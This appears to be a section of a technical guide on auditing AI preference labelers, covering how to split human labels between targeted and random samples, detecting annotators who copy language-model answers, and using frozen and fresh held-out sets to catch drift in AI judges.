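Suppose the AI labeler has labeled 20,000 pairs. It is uncertain about 4,000 of them and wrong on 40% of those. It is confident about the other 16,000, but it is wrong on 80% of the 1,000 that are about cleaning and 5% of the remaining 15,000. The developer knows which pairs are uncertain but doesn't know about the cleaning problem. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 human labels, assuming those labels are correct. Targeted labels go to uncertain pairs, and random labels go to pairs drawn from all 20,000.

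| Targeted and random labels | Errors found | Cleaning pairs seen | Margin of error for the error rate on confident pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 0 | 400 | 0 | No estimate |
| 900 and 100 | 376 | 5 | 6.5 points |
| 700 and 300 | 327 | 15 | 3.7 points |
| 500 and 500 | 279 | 25 | 2.9 points |
| 0 and 1,000 | 158 | 50 | 2.0 points |

Using 300 random labels instead of none finds 73 fewer errors, but the developer sees about 15 cleaning pairs, and the AI labeler is wrong on about 12 of them. Those 12 are roughly half of all the errors that the random sample finds among confident pairs, so someone reading through those errors would probably notice the pattern. Reversing the AI labels on all 1,000 cleaning pairs would then fix 800 errors and create 200, a net reduction of 600, which is more than the 400 errors that 1,000 targeted labels would find.

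With 100 random labels, the developer would see about five cleaning pairs, which might not be enough to reveal the pattern. More generally, a problem that affects 1% of pairs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 random labels, compared with 63% in 100.

A 700–300 split is a reasonable starting point, but it depends on invented error rates, and none of these studies tested different splits. A developer has more reason to sample at random if its AI labeler is new or its policy has just changed a lot. Oh and colleagues' results suggest that selecting more comparisons at random may do little harm.

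The developer should draw the random sample first, from all 20,000 pairs, and use only that sample to estimate the AI labeler's overall error rate. Using all 1,000 human-labeled pairs, which include 327 errors, would give an estimate of about 33%, when the true rate is about 16%.

Weighting each label by one divided by its chance of selection would also correct the estimate, but those weights can harm training. Under the 700–300 split, a label on a confident pair would count about 67 times and one on an uncertain pair about 5 times. Lin and colleagues tested a rule that chose labels for review with probability proportional to their estimated chance of error and used such weights in the loss. On a dataset of car photographs, the resulting model was 11.5% accurate, compared with 86.0% when people reviewed every label above a threshold of suspicion. It is safer to use the random labels to measure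 errors and look for patterns, then direct some of the next round's targeted labels to the weaknesses they reveal.

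## Checking the human labels and detecting drift between rounds

Correcting an AI labeler against human labels works only if the human labels are good. Annotators may be rushed or lack the necessary expertise, and some copy their answers from a language model, so developers need to check the human labels. They also need to keep some of these labels out of training so they can detect when the AI labeler's judgments no longer match human ones.

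### When the human comparisons are poor

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used a small model, Gemma 2B, to simulate an unreliable human. Gemma wrote solutions, many of them wrong, to school mathematics problems and later judged pairs of solutions. A larger model, Mistral 7B, learned to imitate Gemma's solutions and then went through four rounds of DPO on its judgments.

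DPO improved the model when the comparisons were always correct, but it helped little when some were wrong. With a small $\beta$, the policy learned the errors in the comparisons. With a large $\beta$, it stayed too close to the reference model to unlearn the errors in the solutions.

The researchers' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the solutions:

1. The developer splits the solutions into halves and trains a model on each.
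2. Each model writes new solutions for the half it didn't train on, which makes it less likely to repeat memorized mistakes.
3. The supervisor compares each new solution with the existing one. Preferred new solutions replace old ones, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
4. The developer trains a new policy on the repaired dataset, starting again from the original pretrained model.

The table shows the policy's accuracy on the mathematics problems. The middle row shows the DPO variant that performed best by round 4, out of three meant to tolerate noisy labels.

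| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Noise-tolerant DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Noise-tolerant losses generally assume random errors, but a small model's mistakes tend to be systematic. Part of refinement's advantage may also come from restarting each round, which helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiments too.

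Ye and colleagues write that the data improves as long as the supervisor picks the better solution more than half the time, but this also depends on how often the new solution is better. For example, a supervisor might judge 200 pairs in which only one solution is right and identify it 70% of the time. If the new solution is right in 100 pairs, the supervisor accepts 70 good replacements and 30 bad ones. If it is right in only 60, the supervisor accepts 42 of each, and the dataset gets no better. Replacing solutions without any comparisons made the models worse on every task.

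The researchers also had workers write 1,000 answers to general instructions, spending one to two minutes on each. In each of two rounds, workers made 1,000 comparisons per method, taking 30 to 60 seconds per comparison. With GPT-4o as the judge, refinement kept improving a 70-billion-parameter model, while DPO either improved it slowly or leveled off. In both rounds, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human one on more than 20% of the instructions. For example, one person had explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a kind of woodland.

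The human results most resembled the simulations with poor solutions but reliable comparisons, probably because people can judge such answers even in a hurry. The study is therefore good evidence about poor demonstrations but weaker evidence about poor preference labels.

### Annotators who use language models

Estimates of how many annotators use language models depend heavily on the task. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used language models to write summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated a rate of about 30% for a similar task. Asking workers not to use a model, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut this rate by about half.

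More direct evidence suggests that AI use is low on average. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched 408 workers' ChatGPT histories with 712,930 tasks they submitted on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. ChatGPT contributed to 1.0% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once. The true rate may be higher because the researchers couldn't see other AI services, or lower because they studied only weekly ChatGPT users, who may rely on AI more than other workers do.

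A small labeling project can end up with many AI-assisted labels even if the average rate of AI use is low, because 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. If each annotator labels 180 comparisons, 1,000 labels come from five or six people, and one person who copies everything contaminates 18% of them. Workers also had little to lose by using AI. The instructions clearly banned it for 60 of the assisted submissions that had a payment decision, and the workers were paid for all 60.

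Preference labels copied from a language model are hard to spot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about collecting written answers from crowd workers. Of the 100 who had collected such answers, 44 had noticed some that came from language models, most often because of the writing style or unusually fast completion. A choice between A and B has no writing style, so speed is the main clue left.

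Annotators can also lose their independence without trying to cheat. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label themes in quotations from community conversations, and gave some of the people suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but people often adopted them. This changed the distribution of labels and raised the models' measured performance. People with suggestions failed comprehension checks no more often than those without, so ordinary quality checks would probably miss the problem.

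Search engines and language models can help annotators, especially with checking facts, and Liu and colleagues let their annotators consult both. But a label influenced by a model's output is no longer independent evidence about the errors such models make, even if a person made the final choice.

When annotators copy the AI labeler's answers, the labeler appears to improve even though the human data is getting worse. If the labeler agrees with people's own judgments on 80% of pairs and annotators copy its answer on a fifth of all pairs, measured agreement rises to $0.8\times80\%+0.2\times100\%=84\%$. If they copy half, it rises to 90%. Copying also weakens any correction based on the human data. In the wool rug comparison, copying a fifth of the labels would shrink the measured gap between people and the AI labeler from 60 points to 48. Copying from a different model would do similar damage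 to the extent that the two models share biases.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for copying that doesn't require correct answers. The developer has a language model label the same comparisons and groups them by its label. Within each group, the developer calculates how often two annotators agree on the same comparison, then subtracts how often their answers match across two different comparisons.

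For example, suppose that among the comparisons where the model chose response A, 90% of people prefer A on half and 50% prefer it on the rest. Two honest annotators agree 66% of the time on the same comparison but only 58% of the time on different ones, so they score the difference, 8 points. An annotator who copies the model always answers A on these comparisons. That answer matches an honest annotator's 70% of the time, whether the comparisons are the same or different, so the copier scores zero.

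The researchers tried this on 10,461 preference comparisons, replacing some of the annotators with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. Their test ranked a genuine annotator above a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods. However, the developer's model in this experiment was also GPT-4, and the test is less reliable when annotators use a different model. It is best suited to finding people who copy a model's answers outright, and can't be trusted to catch those who blend their own opinion with a model's, as some of Schroeder and colleagues' annotators may have done. It also needs at least two people to label each comparison.

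### Frozen labels and fresh samples

A held-out human set consists of human labels that the developer uses only for checking. It can be frozen, with the same responses and labels in every round, or fresh, with new labels on the current policy's outputs.

Each round, the current AI labeler relabels a frozen set of old responses. A change in the policy can't affect the result, so any change in agreement beyond the labeler's usual random variation means that the labeler has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used this to tell whether a falling quality score came from a worse product or a change in the judge. The judge rescored a frozen set of human-rated responses at regular intervals while it scored new responses.

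In one test, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs when it used 200 frozen items and rescored one for every five new responses, but in only 7% of runs when it used 50 items and rescored one for every twenty. On a second dataset, of summaries, the 200-item setup detected the switch in 83% of runs.

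Frequent checking raises the risk of false alarms. When Li ran an ordinary 5% significance test after every rescored item, it raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li's method instead imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and makes a series of fair bets, one on each item, that the gap between the judge's rating and the human's has moved. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $100 is at most 1%, however often the developer looks. Li ran ten such series, one for each direction of change on each of five criteria, which kept the total chance of a false alarm below 10%.

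A developer who checks once a round has a milder version of this problem. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing at the 0.5% level each round keeps that chance just under 5%.

The frozen set must also be large enough for the method to detect a change in the judge quickly. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, its lower scores made the product look worse. With 200 frozen items and a delay before attributing a drop to the product, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. In another test with a simulated change in the judge, the method reacted too slowly with 50 items and wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

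A frozen set can't show whether an unchanged labeler still works on new responses. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that rated shopping chatbots on a scale from 1 to 5. They repeatedly rewrote each judge's prompt using recent human ratings, then abruptly changed the mix of conversations. In one setup, the judge's average error rose from 0.37 points to 0.66, which was worse than with the original prompt. Further rewriting reduced it to 0.52. A frozen set from before the change would not have revealed the problem. Fitting the judge closely to earlier feedback may have made the problem worse.

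The two kinds of set are most informative together.

| Agreement on the frozen set | Agreement on the fresh sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No sign of drift |
| Falls | Falls | The labeler has changed for the worse |
| Steady | Falls | The new responses are harder to judge, or the annotators have changed |
| Falls | Steady | The labeler has become worse at older kinds of response |

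When the developer retrains the labeler every round, some change on the frozen set is expected, so the developer checks whether agreement has fallen. Frozen labels can also go out of date, so Li recommends relabeling the set periodically. If current annotators relabeled some of the frozen pairs without seeing the old labels, the developer could also see whether people's preferences had shifted along with the model.

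### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose the AI labeler agrees with people on 80% of a fresh sample of 300 pairs. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{300}}\approx0.023,$$

or 2.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points. This is enough to notice a collapse but not a gradual decline.

Comparing two rounds takes more labels because both estimates contain sampling error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75% with a two-sided 5% test, each independent sample needs about

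$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.8\times0.2+0.75\times0.25)}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}090$$

labels, or roughly 1,100. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With only 300 labels in each sample, the chance of detecting this fall is about 31%. A fall to 70% needs about 290 labels per sample, while a fall to 78% needs about 6,500.

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference pair costs $1.30. At that price, 1,100 labels cost $1,430, which is more than the cost of the 1,000 human training labels in the earlier example. A developer can save money by pooling labels from several rounds, but will then detect drift later.

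A frozen set needs far fewer labels than fresh samples because both versions of the labeler judge the same pairs. Suppose the new version gives a different answer on 10% of pairs, going from right to wrong on 7.5% and from wrong to right on 2.5%. Agreement again falls by 5 points, but about 310 pairs are enough to detect the drop with the same test and 80% chance. The developer pays people to label the frozen set only once. Fresh samples need new human labels each time, so it makes sense to spend most of the audit budget on them.

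### Comparing the labeler with human raters

Agreement on fresh samples can also fall because the new responses being compared are closer in quality, as happened when Meta's chat models improved. One way to account for this is to compare the AI labeler with individual human raters on the same items.

Netflix uses an AI judge to check short explanations of why it recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly audit of the judge on about 300 explanations, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority decides the correct label. On every measure, the judge must score no more than two standard deviations below the average rater, with the standard deviation calculated from the raters' own scores.

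The limit adapts to the difficulty of the sample, but it can also become too lenient. If three raters score 92%, 88% and 84%, the average is 88%, the standard deviation is 4 points, and the judge needs at least 80%. If they score 95%, 85% and 75%, the judge needs only 65%. A standard deviation calculated from three raters is also a very rough estimate.

The check is also stricter on the judge than on the raters because the majority includes each rater's own vote. Suppose three raters and the judge are each independently right 80% of the time. Each rater then matches the majority 84% of the time, but the judge matches it only 74% of the time. Comparing each rater only with the other raters would remove this disadvantage.

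The judge passed every weekly audit during a five-week test, so Netflix has not yet had to use its response to a failed audit. Reviewers still found recurring problems that the scores did not reflect. For example, the explanations sometimes compared stand-up specials that shared surface features but came from very different cultural contexts.

### Why audit labels stay out of training

Training the AI labeler on the audit labels would inflate its agreement with them, as it would for labels used for correction. Suppose the labeler has memorized 100 of 300 audit labels while its agreement on other pairs has fallen from 80% to 75%. It would then match all 100 memorized labels and about 150 of the other 200, so its measured agreement would rise from 80% to 83% despite the decline on other pairs.

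Audit labels can also leak into training indirectly. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a labeler and keeps the one that scores best on 300 audit labels, its score will be about 4 points too high on average, assuming the versions make independent errors. Using audit labels as examples in the labeler's prompt can also inflate its score. It is therefore better to choose between versions on a separate set, and to keep all comparisons for a given prompt on the same side of the split.

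Frozen labels have to stay out of training permanently. Fresh labels can be added to the training data after their audit, which recovers some of their cost, provided that the next audit uses new labels. Kong and colleagues reuse their labels this way.

### What a failed audit should trigger

After a failed audit, the developer should stop adding the AI labeler's new labels to the training set. Li likewise recommends not trusting a changed judge until someone has rechecked it against human labels. Labels collected since the last successful audit are also suspect, so a developer who accumulates data should remove or relabel them.

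The developer next has different people relabel part of the sample, since the original human labels could be wrong. If the new labels confirm the problem, the frozen set helps locate it. If agreement has also fallen on the frozen set, the simplest fix is to return to the previous version of the labeler. If it has fallen only on fresh responses, the previous version probably has the same weakness, so the developer needs human labels on the kinds of response where the labeler fails, both to retrain it and to estimate its bias again.

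A policy that has already trained on the bad labels should restart from a version that hasn't. The repaired labeler then needs to pass an audit on new human labels, since the developer used the old sample to diagnose the problem. Netflix also requires human review of a retuned judge before deployment, and keeps the previous scoring instructions in case the new ones fail.

Responding quickly to drift can limit the error it causes. In Kleinkop and colleagues' experiment, rewriting the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 ratings exceeded a strict limit led to an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 when rewriting it on a fixed schedule. But the researchers assumed that human ratings arrived immediately for every conversation, and 20 ratings can reveal only large changes. A preference loop could use small, frequent checks to catch sudden failures and a larger audit before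 each new round of training.
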